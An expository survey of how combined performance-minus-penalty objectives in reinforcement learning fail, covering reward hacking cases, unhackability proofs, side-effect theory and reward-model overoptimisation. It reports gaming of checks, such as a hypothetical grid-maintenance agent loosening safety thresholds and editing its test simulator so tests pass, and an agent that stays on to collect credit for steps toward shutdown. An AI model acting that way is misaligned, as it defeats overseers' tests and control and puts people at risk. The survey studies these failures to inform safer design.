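# Performance objectives and safety penalties: how a combined objective for a capable AI system goes wrong

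## Performance, penalties and the score that combines them

Engineers usually train an AI system using a numerical score. The system acts, a program scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Where the task can also do harm, designers often deduct points for the harm, so a single score combines credit for getting the job done with a penalty for damage along the way. The method is simple, and robotics researchers use it routinely. Its difficulties arise because the score doesn't measure exactly what its designers want.

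### Agents, policies and returns

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The *agent* is the system that acts, and its *environment* is everything it acts on. At each step the agent receives a description of the current situation, takes an action, and then gets a *reward*, which is a single positive or negative number. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation, and training is a search for a better policy.

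The *return* is the sum of the rewards from one complete run. (For tasks with no natural end, designers usually multiply a reward that arrives k steps later by γ^k, with γ a little below 1, so that the sum stays finite.) Luck affects any single run, so one policy is better than another if it has a higher *expected return*, which is the average return over all the runs a policy could produce, each weighted by its probability. A policy that earns 10 on half its runs and 0 on the other half has an expected return of 5. A policy that earns 5 every time has the same expected return, so maximising expected return doesn't favour either policy.

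These definitions don't guarantee that the reward is a good measure of anything. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes the usual problem. A designer has preferences over outcomes that could in principle be expressed as a true reward function. Those preferences are too complex to write down exactly, so the agent maximises a proxy reward function that only approximates them. The *true objective* is what the designers want, including everything the score leaves out. A *proxy* is any measurable score that stands in for the true objective, such as a few lines of code that count parcels or a neural network that predicts which of two results people would prefer. *Misspecification* is a mismatch between the true objective and the proxy.

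The true objective is partly an idealisation, because designers may disagree with each other or discover what they want only after seeing what they got. For most purposes it is enough to assume that some outcomes are worse, in the designers' own judgment, than their scores indicate.

### One number from two terms

Write R for the *performance term*, the part of the score that measures how well the system does the task, and P for the *safety penalty*, the part that designers subtract for recorded harm or risk. The *combined objective* is

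R − λP

where λ, the *penalty weight*, says how much performance one unit of penalty cancels. With λ = 5, one recorded collision wipes out five units of performance.

Versions of this formula are in current use. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues at MIT and Amazon (2026) study a humanoid robot that has to keep clear of a person. They write the standard penalty method as the task reward minus β times max{h, 0}, where h is a measure of harm that rises above zero only when the robot enters forbidden space. Because of the maximum, the robot is penalized for entering that space but gets no extra reward for staying farther away from it. They propose a replacement, partly because the weight β is hard to choose, since a small weight permits violations and a large one makes the robot overcautious.

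Robots that carry things around factories and warehouses are scored in a similar way. The reward in *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (2026) is a plain sum. It gives credit for collecting and delivering parts and for progress towards a machine or the drop-off area, and it subtracts penalties for time, for the start of each collision, and for every time step a collision lasts. The warehouse task in *JaxRobotarium* (2025), a benchmark for teams of robots, gives 1 point for each package loaded and 3 for each package delivered, and includes a collision term with a weight of 0. The task handles collisions outside the score, through a barrier function that corrects an unsafe command before the robot carries it out. A shelf-moving task in the same benchmark has the same arrangement.

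A combined objective adds all its terms into one number, and a maximiser responds only to that number. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) illustrates this with a calculation. A car has to travel 1 km at 30 km/h. It earns up to 1 point for holding the right speed at each time step, with ten steps a second, and loses 1 point for a collision.

- A perfect drive takes 120 seconds and scores 1,200.
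- A car that drives perfectly for half the route and then crashes scores 600 − 1 = 599.
- A car that never moves scores 25, because the formula still awards a quarter of a point per step at zero speed and the run ends after ten seconds.

The score ranks the car that crashes halfway 574 points above the car that stays parked, though most people would prefer the parked car. The formula's recognisable safety term, a collision penalty, subtracts only one point, as much as the car earns in a tenth of a second of good driving. The crashed run scores 601 points less than the perfect one, and 600 of those points are lost because the car never drove the second half of the route. The penalty would have to exceed 575 points for standing still to score higher than crashing halfway.

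The division into "performance" and "safety" therefore exists for the designer. An engineer could move the collision deduction into the performance term and call the result "net driving quality". Every policy would keep the same total, and so the same rank. The labels do help people, who can plot the two terms separately and see which of them moved, but the maximisation makes no use of them. (Methods that keep harm outside the sum, as a separate limit, are a different matter.)

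Adding the terms together also assumes that they belong on one scale. The general form of this assumption in reinforcement learning is the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that a single reward can encode only goals that leave no room for values with no common unit, or for incomparable outcomes, where neither is better and they are not equal. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton claimed in 2021 that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, such as R − λP. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes their view that such a reward is sufficient in general. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions under which the hypothesis holds, and goals that include a fixed limit do not always meet them.

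How much this matters seems to depend on the harm. A warehouse already puts a price on late parcels and broken goods, so comparing them on a common scale raises few problems. But whoever sets λ to weigh deliveries against injuries to people is making a substantive moral claim, perhaps without having thought about it.

### The CoastRunners boat

A combined objective can fail because of R alone, since R is itself a proxy. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case. Most people take the goal of the boat-racing video game CoastRunners to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed the points would reflect the goal and included the game in an internal benchmark for learning systems on racing games.

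The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track, but it scored 20 percent higher on average than human players, and higher than a boat could by completing the course normally.

Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means gaining a high proxy score in a way that serves the true objective badly. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use their title phrase for much the same thing, and they place the fault in the specification of the task rather than in the learning algorithm, which did its job. The boat's behaviour in the lagoon is a success if the aim is to test whether an algorithm can find high-scoring behaviour, but a failure if the aim is to finish the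 race. In their analysis, the targets were intermediate rewards, which designers add to make a task easier to learn, and these rewards changed which policy was best.

Rewarding only the final result does not remove the difficulty. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over. A fuller specification would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Designers can easily leave out such conditions, even though each is obvious once stated.

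The boat in CoastRunners crashed and caught fire as it circled a lagoon. It circled because the performance term kept rewarding it for hitting targets but did not reward it for finishing the race. A modest penalty for each crash would probably have made it circle more carefully. A penalty large enough to outweigh the reward from the targets would have stopped the circling, but it would still not have given the agent a reason to finish.

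The boat example comes from a game and was harmless. Marklund and colleagues note that most reported cases of reward hacking are benign and that designers can typically fix the objective once they have seen the problem. The boat example is instructive mainly because specialists had looked at the score and expected it to track the goal.

### Side effects and reward hacking as separate problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), published six months before OpenAI described the boat, lists five research problems about accidents in machine learning. Three of them concern oversight that takes too many resources to provide often, exploration that does damage while the system is still learning, and behaviour in surroundings unlike those of training. The other two, negative side effects and reward hacking, both arise when designers write down the wrong objective,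 but the paper lists them separately.

The running example is an office cleaning robot. Suppose its designers reward it for moving a box across a room, and the quickest route goes through a vase of water. The score measures the task correctly but gives no weight to anything else in the room, so even a tiny gain in speed justifies breaking the vase. The broken vase is a negative side effect. If the designers instead reward the robot for seeing no messes, it can close its eyes, and if they reward it for each mess it cleans up, it can make messes in order to clean them. In these cases the score mismeasures the task itself, which Amodei and colleagues call reward hacking.

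A safety penalty is the natural way to discourage a robot from knocking over a vase. Amodei and colleagues point out that a designer who foresees this problem can always attach a negative reward to it. But a robot could do many other kinds of damage, such as shorting a socket or damaging a wall, and they note that it may not be feasible to list and penalise them all. Any harm missing from P adds nothing to the penalty, whatever the value of λ.

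The performance term in a combined objective can therefore reward the wrong thing, as the game's points did, and the penalty can omit harms that the designers care about. The penalty, P, is also a proxy. It counts harm that a sensor, test or person has recorded, so a system can lower the count by preventing harm or by keeping it from being recorded.

Marklund and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which this happens on a large scale. A coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid, and its score depends on the number of outages and on periodic simulation tests of performance and risk. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, which trip when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, and outages fall. It then modifies the simulator so that the code keeps passing the tests. Both parts of the score look good while the risk of a catastrophic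 blackout rises, even though the score includes a measure of risk. No one has reported such an event, and the example depends on an agent with a good deal of access and skill.

### Two plans for a warehouse robot

In an invented example, a robot carries parcels from shelves to a loading dock. Its owners gain 1 unit of value for every parcel it delivers and lose 2 units for every item it breaks, so the true value of a shift is the number of parcels delivered minus twice the number of breakages. The robot's policy can be either Plan A, which is slow and careful, or Plan B, which is fast but breaks three items. A warehouse system records all three breakages.

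| Plan | Parcels delivered | Recorded breakages | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (slow) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B (fast) | 10 | 3 | 10 − (2 × 3) = 4 |

The performance term R is the number of parcels, and the safety penalty P is the number of recorded breakages. Plan A leaves the owners 2 units better off than plan B, but plan B scores higher on parcels alone, 10 to 6. The designers' choice of λ determines which plan scores higher on the combined objective, R − λP.

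In this case, the designers know their true objective, it fits in one short formula, only one kind of harm exists, and the record of that harm is complete. Few real tasks meet any of these conditions. Can anyone write a score that is safe to maximise when they don't hold? And if the performance term is already a flawed proxy, what does adding a penalty to it change?

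## When a proxy is safe to maximise

### Proxies that never mislead

A cautious designer might want a proxy whose expected return never rises while the expected true return falls. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls such a proxy *unhackable*. More exactly, a proxy and a true objective are *hackable* if they rank some two available policies in strictly opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may give the same score to two policies when one is truly better. The definition does not depend on how training searches through policies, so an unhackable proxy would be safe whichever route the search took.

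The warehouse robot shows how demanding this is. Its owners value a shift at the number of parcels minus twice the number of breakages. Suppose that the designers set λ to 1.5 instead of 2 and that the robot can also stay parked.

| Plan | True value | Score with λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A (slow) | 6 | 6 |
| B (fast) | 4 | 5.5 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 |

The score ranks the three plans correctly, so on these three it is unhackable. But the robot could also toss a weighted coin at the start of each shift, following plan A with probability 0.8 and staying parked otherwise. On average it would deliver 4.8 parcels and break nothing, so its score and its true value would both be 4.8. The owners would be better off with the coin than with plan B, whose true value is 4, but plan B scores higher, at 5.5. The same problem arises for any λ other than 2. Plan B scores 10 − 3λ, and mixtures of plan A and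 parking cover every average from 0 to 6, so some mixture falls between plan B's score and its true value, and the score ranks that mixture and plan B in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, when the system may choose any policy, including randomised ones, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one of them is *trivial* or the two are *equivalent*. A trivial reward function gives every policy the same expected return, as a constant reward does, and equivalent reward functions rank all policies in the same order. A trivial proxy is useless for training, and an equivalent one is as hard to write as the true objective.

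The reason is that expected return is linear in a policy's *visit counts*. The visit count n(s, a) is the average number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted by γ. The expected return is the sum of r(s, a) × n(s, a) over all states and actions, where r is the reward.

Each policy then corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Policies with the same expected return lie on a flat surface. If the surfaces for the proxy and the true objective cross at a point, they bound a wedge in which the proxy return is higher than at that point and the true return is lower. Policies that randomise fill a solid region, so at least one of them lies in the wedge. The wedge disappears only if the two surfaces coincide.

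The theorem still applies if the system may choose only policies within some small margin of the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. Each of these sets contains a small solid region, which is enough for the proof. The bad cases are therefore not limited to strange policies that no one would train.

It also doesn't matter how the designers construct the proxy. If R and P each assign a number to every action in every state, then so does R − λP, so it is an ordinary reward function. Subtracting a penalty tilts the flat surfaces, and a sensible penalty, like the warehouse one, tilts them towards those of the true objective. But the proxy and the true objective remain a hackable pair unless the tilt is exactly right.

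### Choosing from a short list

The results are more encouraging when the system has only finitely many policies to choose from, as it does if it must act deterministically in a finite environment. If at least two of those policies differ in their visit counts, every true objective has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it. To find one, Skalse and colleagues gradually change the true reward function into its negative. Two policies must have equal value before their ranking can reverse, and the reward function at the first such tie is the proxy.

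Unhackable proxies exist, but simple shortcuts often fail to produce them. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If designers reward only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable. If they reward only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, while the owner gets 1 from the first plan and 2 from the second. Ignoring differences in importance is also risky. Equal rewards for all three rooms are unhackable when the rooms' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable when the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, because it is then worth more than the other two rooms combined.

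As a rough rule, leaving things out of the score is safe if together they matter less than any single thing it includes. This holds only if the robot doesn't randomise. In the earlier case, where only the kitchen is missing from the score, a robot that cleans the attic on half of its runs scores 0.5, and one that cleans the kitchen every time scores 0. Their true values are 0.5 and 1, so the score ranks them in the wrong order.

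Skalse and colleagues suggest that their definition may be too strict. It is symmetric, so a policy with a low proxy score and great true value makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never find that policy. Their example is an agent that happens to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. The definition also treats a trivial reversal the same as a disastrous one. The results cover only environments with finitely many states and actions, where the true objective is a reward function. A hackable proxy therefore lacks the guarantee, but this doesn't establish whether training on it will go wrong, or how badly.

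### When the score leaves out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) examines how badly maximising a proxy can turn out. In its model, people care about L attributes of the world and want more of each, but resources are limited, so at some point raising one attribute means lowering another. A robot's score covers only J of the L attributes. The robot changes the world step by step, and its score either rises to the maximum the limits allow or grows without bound.

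Their example is a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the score, since well-being is extremely hard to measure. As the system optimises this score, total utility rises, levels off and then falls below where it began. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

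The best allocation gives 5 to each attribute, for a total of 20. A system that maximises the sum of revenue and engagement gives each about 7.1 and leaves the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.1. The squared budget, taken literally, limits the damage, because pushing an attribute below zero uses up resources again. The paper's main theorem concerns worlds with no such limit, where lowering an attribute always frees resources for the others.

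In those worlds, the loss can be arbitrarily large if two conditions hold. First, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded (*compact*) set. Loosely, a large enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one attribute missing from the score can fall far enough.

The proof starts with any level of utility. The feasible states that are at least that good form a compact set, so one of them has the highest score. From that state, the robot can take a little from an attribute the score omits and use the freed resources to raise one it includes. The new state scores higher than anything in the set, so a robot that keeps improving its score must eventually push utility below the chosen level, however low that level is.

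The first condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. For example, a delivery company might value speed, x, and care, y. It has a fixed number of staff, so x + y cannot exceed 0, where 0 is an arbitrary reference point. Its utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), so each further gain in speed or care adds less utility than the last. The robot is scored on speed alone.

| Speed (the score) | Care | Utility |
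|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −3.1 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 1 | −1 | −3.1 |
| 3 | −3 | −20.1 |
| 5 | −5 | −148.4 |

The company starts out too slow, so the first unit of extra speed helps it. After that, each gain in speed helps less and each loss of care does more harm.

A safety penalty can protect care by including it in the score. In the model this raises J by one, but if J is still less than L, the theorem still applies to the attributes that remain omitted. Many penalties, such as the humanoid robot's penalty for entering forbidden space, stop at zero once the system is safe enough. These penalties don't meet the theorem's assumption that the score always rises with every attribute it covers, but the proof needs only one such attribute, which the performance term often supplies.

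The result is about where optimisation ends. It doesn't limit how much good the robot does on the way, and a robot that stops early may leave everyone better off. The result also assumes that the score never changes.

### Two remedies in the same model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two ways to make a proxy safe to maximise. In one, the robot keeps every attribute the proxy omits at its starting value. If the proxy also scores the included attributes just as people would value them with everything else held fixed, then every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. This is hard in practice because the robot would have to leave alone a large number of things that nobody has listed for it.

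The other remedy is to let a person revise the score, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This alone does not guarantee safety, because in the worst case the robot raises its score slightly by destroying a great deal of something the score omits, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only when that frees resources for an included one.

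With an efficient robot, the person should reward the attributes that currently give the most utility per unit of resource. At the start of the delivery example, a little more speed is worth about 2.7 per unit and a little more care about 0.4, so the person should reward speed. When speed and care both reach 0 on their scales, each is worth 1 per unit and trading one for the other no longer helps, so the person should stop the robot. This works only if the robot moves slowly enough for the person to react and doesn't interfere with revisions to its reward.

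Combining the remedies gives a stronger result. If the robot disturbs nothing outside the score, and at each step the person rewards the attributes that are most and least valuable per unit of resource, the process converges on the best possible state. This requires both sets of assumptions and fairly regular diminishing returns, and the paper acknowledges that each would be hard to achieve in practice.

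### Rewarding a step towards the goal

A score can also go wrong by including too much. People often value something only because it leads to something else, and a score that rewards it directly treats a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies this in an environment with three states.

1. In the *common state* the reward is 0. An agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
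2. In the *instrumental state* the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the goal.
3. In the *terminal state*, the goal, the reward is a large number M. The agent then returns to the common state.

The best policy always tries to move. If M is 100 and ε is 0.01, the agent spends most of its time in the common state, occasionally passes through the other two, and averages about 0.97 per step. The worst policy moves to the instrumental state and stays there, earning −1 per step.

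Suppose the designers want to encourage progress and change the reward for the instrumental state from −1 to 5. An agent that keeps cycling through all three states now averages about 1.03 per step on the proxy, while one that stops at the instrumental state averages 5. Maximising the proxy therefore gives the worst policy available, even though the proxy still rewards the goal twenty times as much as the instrumental state.

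The tipping point is εM/(1 + ε), which is about 0.99 here, so a halfway reward of 0.5 would do no harm. But as the goal becomes harder to revisit, the tipping point falls as a share of M, and a smaller reward for the means, relative to M, is enough to make the best policy pursue the means instead of the goal. Marklund and colleagues prove this for proxies that mix the true reward with the *value* of a state, which is the future reward expected from that state relative to the long-run average. If value's share of the mixture stays above some fixed minimum, however small, the proxy's best policy earns −1 per step when M is large enough and ε is small enough.

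The result occurs because the environment lets the agent reach the high-reward state only rarely, but lets it stay as long as it likes in a state that is valuable only because of where it leads. The CoastRunners boat had a similar opportunity because the targets in the lagoon kept reappearing. Marklund and colleagues also point to a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent has to cross a ladder to get a key, it climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

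Learned rewards are prone to this because people comparing two short clips of behaviour may pick the one that ends in a promising position, while the usual fitting method assumes that their choice reflects only the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues show that, with unlimited data on suitable one-step comparisons, the fitted reward equals the value function plus a constant. In the three-state environment, this is enough to produce the worst policy whenever M is slightly above 1.

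The same mistake could affect a reward meant to promote safety. In one of their hypothetical cases, the designers want an agent to shut down, and the learned reward includes credit for steps towards shutting down. The agent then earns more reward by staying on and repeating those steps. They have proved the theorem only for the three-state environment, and they expect their definition of the mixture to be too restrictive for real learned rewards.

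### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

Rewarding progress doesn't have to change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell published a method in 1999, called *potential-based shaping*, that adds intermediate rewards without this side effect. Skalse and colleagues restate it as part of their proofs. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

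to the reward whenever the agent goes from state s to state s′. Moving to a state with a higher potential earns a bonus, and leaving it again costs the agent the bonus.

Over a whole run these additions cancel. The amount γΦ(s′) added on entering a state offsets the Φ(s′) subtracted at the next step, once the discount is taken into account, and only the potential of the starting state remains. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, and their order doesn't change. (In a task that ends, the potential of the final states also has to be zero, or the last term would remain.)

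In the three-state environment, let the instrumental state have a potential of 5 and the other two a potential of 0, with γ = 0.99. An agent that enters the instrumental state gets a bonus of 4.95. If it leaves at the next step, it gets a penalty of 5, which discounts to 4.95. If it stays forever, it gets a penalty of 0.05 at every step, and these penalties also add up to 4.95 once discounted. Staying in the instrumental state therefore earns nothing extra, whereas under the plain reward of 5 the agent earned 5 for every step it stayed.

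A shaped reward is thus equivalent to the original in the sense of Skalse and colleagues' theorem. Shaping makes learning easier but leaves any existing misspecification in place. It also cannot serve as a safety penalty. Designers add a safety penalty because the best policy under R alone does harm, so the penalty must change which policy is best, and shaping cannot do that.

### How much a safe score has to specify

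In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues derive a minimum, measured in bits, for how much information about what people want the penalty would need to carry. In their model, the designer fixes a proxy in advance, without knowing which outcomes the environment will make possible. A very capable agent then learns exactly how the environment works and maximises the proxy.

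The bound uses three quantities. True rewards lie between −1 and 1.

- The *safety threshold*, t, is the average true reward below which the paper counts performance as catastrophic.
- The *uninformed level*, q, is roughly the true reward to expect when a capable agent maximises a score that contains no information about what people want. (Formally, it is the average in that case plus half the standard deviation.)
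- The *attainability*, p, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the possible environments. The bound uses the highest such chance for any outcome.

If the agent's average true reward is at least t, the proxy must contain at least D/p bits of information about the true objective, where

D = t log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q)).

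D is a standard measure of the difference between two probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here it is the price in bits of raising a chance of success from q to t. With a threshold of 0.5 and an uninformed level of 0.01,

D = 0.5 log₂(50) + 0.5 log₂(0.505) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits.

If the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, p is 0.000001 and the proxy needs at least 2.33 million bits.

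The paper explains the division by p with a simplified case. Suppose each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and all outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups. The environment will make one group attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. The agent will pick the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. For the result to be safe half of the time, the outcome with the highest proxy reward has to be safe in about half of the million groups. By chance, it would be safe in only one in a hundred. The designer needs about 2.33 bits of information for each group, and information about one group doesn't help with another.

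2.33 million bits is about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. A yes-or-no judgment from a person supplies at most one bit, so a designer relying only on such judgments would need at least 2.3 million of them. A hand-written formula contains far less information. Ten lines of code with 80 characters each hold at most 6,400 bits at eight bits per character, so a penalty written in a few lines would barely affect the total. A reward model that starts from a network trained on human writing could contain much more.

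Marklund and colleagues consider much larger numbers. For a coding agent, they treat an outcome as a full record of future prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The terabyte figure may not apply to D, which depends on how rare good outcomes are rather than how long their descriptions are, and grows only with the logarithm of that rarity. At a threshold of 0.5, D reaches a terabyte only if q is around 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. That could be right if nearly every conceivable record is worthless noise, but no one has measured q.

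### Outcomes that resemble each other

Assuming that true rewards are independent across outcomes raises the bound more than any other assumption. Under this assumption, learning that it is bad to break a vase on Monday gives no information about breaking one on Tuesday. Real preferences have many patterns, and people communicate them through rules and examples that cover many cases. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem to address it.

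Theorem 2 divides the outcomes into known groups, or *cells*. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, so one example is enough to learn the reward for the whole cell. Rewards are independent between cells. The bound keeps its form, but p is now the chance that the agent could reach any outcome in a cell. This fixes the most artificial part of Theorem 1, since a designer no longer needs a separate example for each of a billion near-identical outcomes.

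How far the bound falls depends on how attainability varies within a cell. Marklund and colleagues consider an environment without randomness and assume that outcomes in the same cell are equally attainable, so the agent can reach either all of them or none. The chance of reaching the cell then equals the chance of reaching any one outcome in it, and the bound stays at 2.33 million bits. If instead a cell contained ten million outcomes, each independently attainable with the same one-in-a-million chance, the agent could almost certainly reach at least one. Then p would be close to 1, and the bound would drop to about 2.33 bits.

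Neither extreme is realistic. Similar outcomes probably tend to be possible or impossible together, which partly supports the paper's assumption. But a capable agent is good at finding some way to reach a broad kind of result. The large numbers therefore depend on a claim about real environments that the theorem assumes.

Theorem 2 also retains the assumption that cells are independent. People who object to broken vases usually object to broken windows, and a learner can use such connections even when the two rewards are not identical. The paper leaves these weaker forms of generalisation to future work. Both theorems also assume that knowing which outcomes are possible gives no clue to which are good, and that the designer supplies the whole proxy before the agent starts. Marklund and colleagues suggest relaxing the last assumption by letting the agent keep learning what people want as it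 works. They prove separately that a proxy with very little information can still be useful if the agent optimises it only weakly.

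## How the gap between score and intent changes with capability

A proxy that works when a system optimises it weakly may fail when a more capable system optimises it well. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, treat it as a known trend that reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter. They argue that a score compresses everything people care about into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can earn the same mark. Training searches for whatever earns the mark most easily, and a more capable model gives it more ways to do so.

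But capability could also help. A more capable system may do the real task well enough not to need a loophole, and may better understand what its designers meant. To see which effect is larger, researchers need to compare systems of different ability on the same flawed score and on a second score, kept out of training, that tracks the true objective.

### Cars that never merge

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early controlled study of this kind in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used four simulations: highway traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies over a river. They wrote nine proxies with three kinds of flaw, trained policies on each proxy, and measured the true reward separately.

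- In a *misweighting*, the proxy counts the right things but gets their relative importance wrong. A combined objective with the wrong λ has this flaw.
- In an *ontological* misspecification, the proxy measures the wrong quantity for the right concept, such as average speed in place of average commute time.
- In a *scope* misspecification, the proxy measures the right quantity in too small an area, such as speed only near a junction.

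To vary capability, they mostly changed the size of the neural network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. As a check, they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

In the best-known case, a policy controls some of the cars joining a highway from a ramp, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little, but larger networks kept their cars stopped on the ramp. Stopping a car can raise the average speed. In an invented example, ten cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the eleventh car merges, everyone slows to 25 metres per second, so the average is 25. If it stays on the ramp, the other ten continue at 30 and the average over all eleven is about 27, a higher score even though the stopped car never reaches its destination.

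Across the nine proxies, the true reward fell in five cases, and in four of those the fall was abrupt.

| Kind of flaw | Proxies | True reward fell | Abrupt shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ontological | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Wrong weights did the least damage, which is mildly reassuring for designers who worry about choosing λ exactly, but nine hand-picked proxies are limited evidence. One of the three misweightings that seemed harmless also looks less so when capability is measured by length of training. In Riverraid, where the proxy penalised jerky movement too little, longer training eventually lowered the true reward.

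Whether some of the five results count as failures also depends on what one accepts as the true objective. In the insulin simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk, and larger networks reduced it. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the true reward was the expected cost of treatment to a poorer patient, and the larger networks used more insulin. In the COVID simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. The true reward fell because it included the political cost of restricting people before they could see much illness. Many people would choose the larger networks' policies in both cases, but the policies in the three traffic failures are harder to defend.

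Capability clearly helped with one proxy. It rewarded the Riverraid plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's own score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. (Some agents did find a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.)

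### Abrupt shifts

Pan and colleagues call the sudden drops *phase transitions*. The cars stop merging once the network exceeds a certain size. A designer who tested only a series of smaller networks would see the proxy and the true reward stay in line with each other, and couldn't predict from that trend how the next larger network would behave.

Checking that the proxy correlates with the true reward would not have given much warning either. The correlation was positive in nearly all the cases they examined, including ones where hacking occurred. The exception was the merging task scored on average speed. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that people had judged acceptable. Every detector did poorly on at least one task, where its chance of ranking a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one was below 60 percent,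 compared with 50 percent for guessing.

It is unclear how common such shifts are outside these simulations. The four-in-nine figure comes from proxies that the researchers built to study misspecification, and the networks they used were tiny by later standards.

### More pressure on a learned score

Language models usually get their scores from a *reward model*, a trained network that predicts how people would rate an output. Measuring the gap between its predictions and people's real preferences takes a great many human judgments. To avoid collecting them, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold standard", and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion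 parameters, on those labels. Then they optimised language models against the proxies and tracked how the gold score changed.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. To describe the curve, they measured how far optimisation had moved the model from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. Let d be its square root. When the method is *best-of-n*, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy likes best, the gold score is

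G = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. Reinforcement learning gives a similar curve, with log d in place of the d inside the brackets. Take α = 1 and β = 0.25 as an example. The gold score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers, and it is back to zero at d = 4, or the best of about 24 million. By then all that searching has produced an answer no better than the first one. Gao and colleagues fitted their formula to values of n up to 1,000 before testing it at 60,000.

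More optimisation against the same proxy therefore did harm past a certain point, but using a larger language model did not make this worse. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same distance and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold. The larger one gained less from optimisation because it started out better. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' traffic results. The results may differ because Pan and colleagues' smallest networks could not carry out the hack at all, whereas both language models could already produce answers that a reward model overrates, such as overlong ones. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and they warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model actively, so the pattern may not hold for stronger ones.

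Better reward models delay the fall, though improvement is slow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the divergence the designer allows. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation has nothing reliable left to work on. Leaving constants aside, doubling the gain means raising M to the fourth power, so a designer who began with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion.

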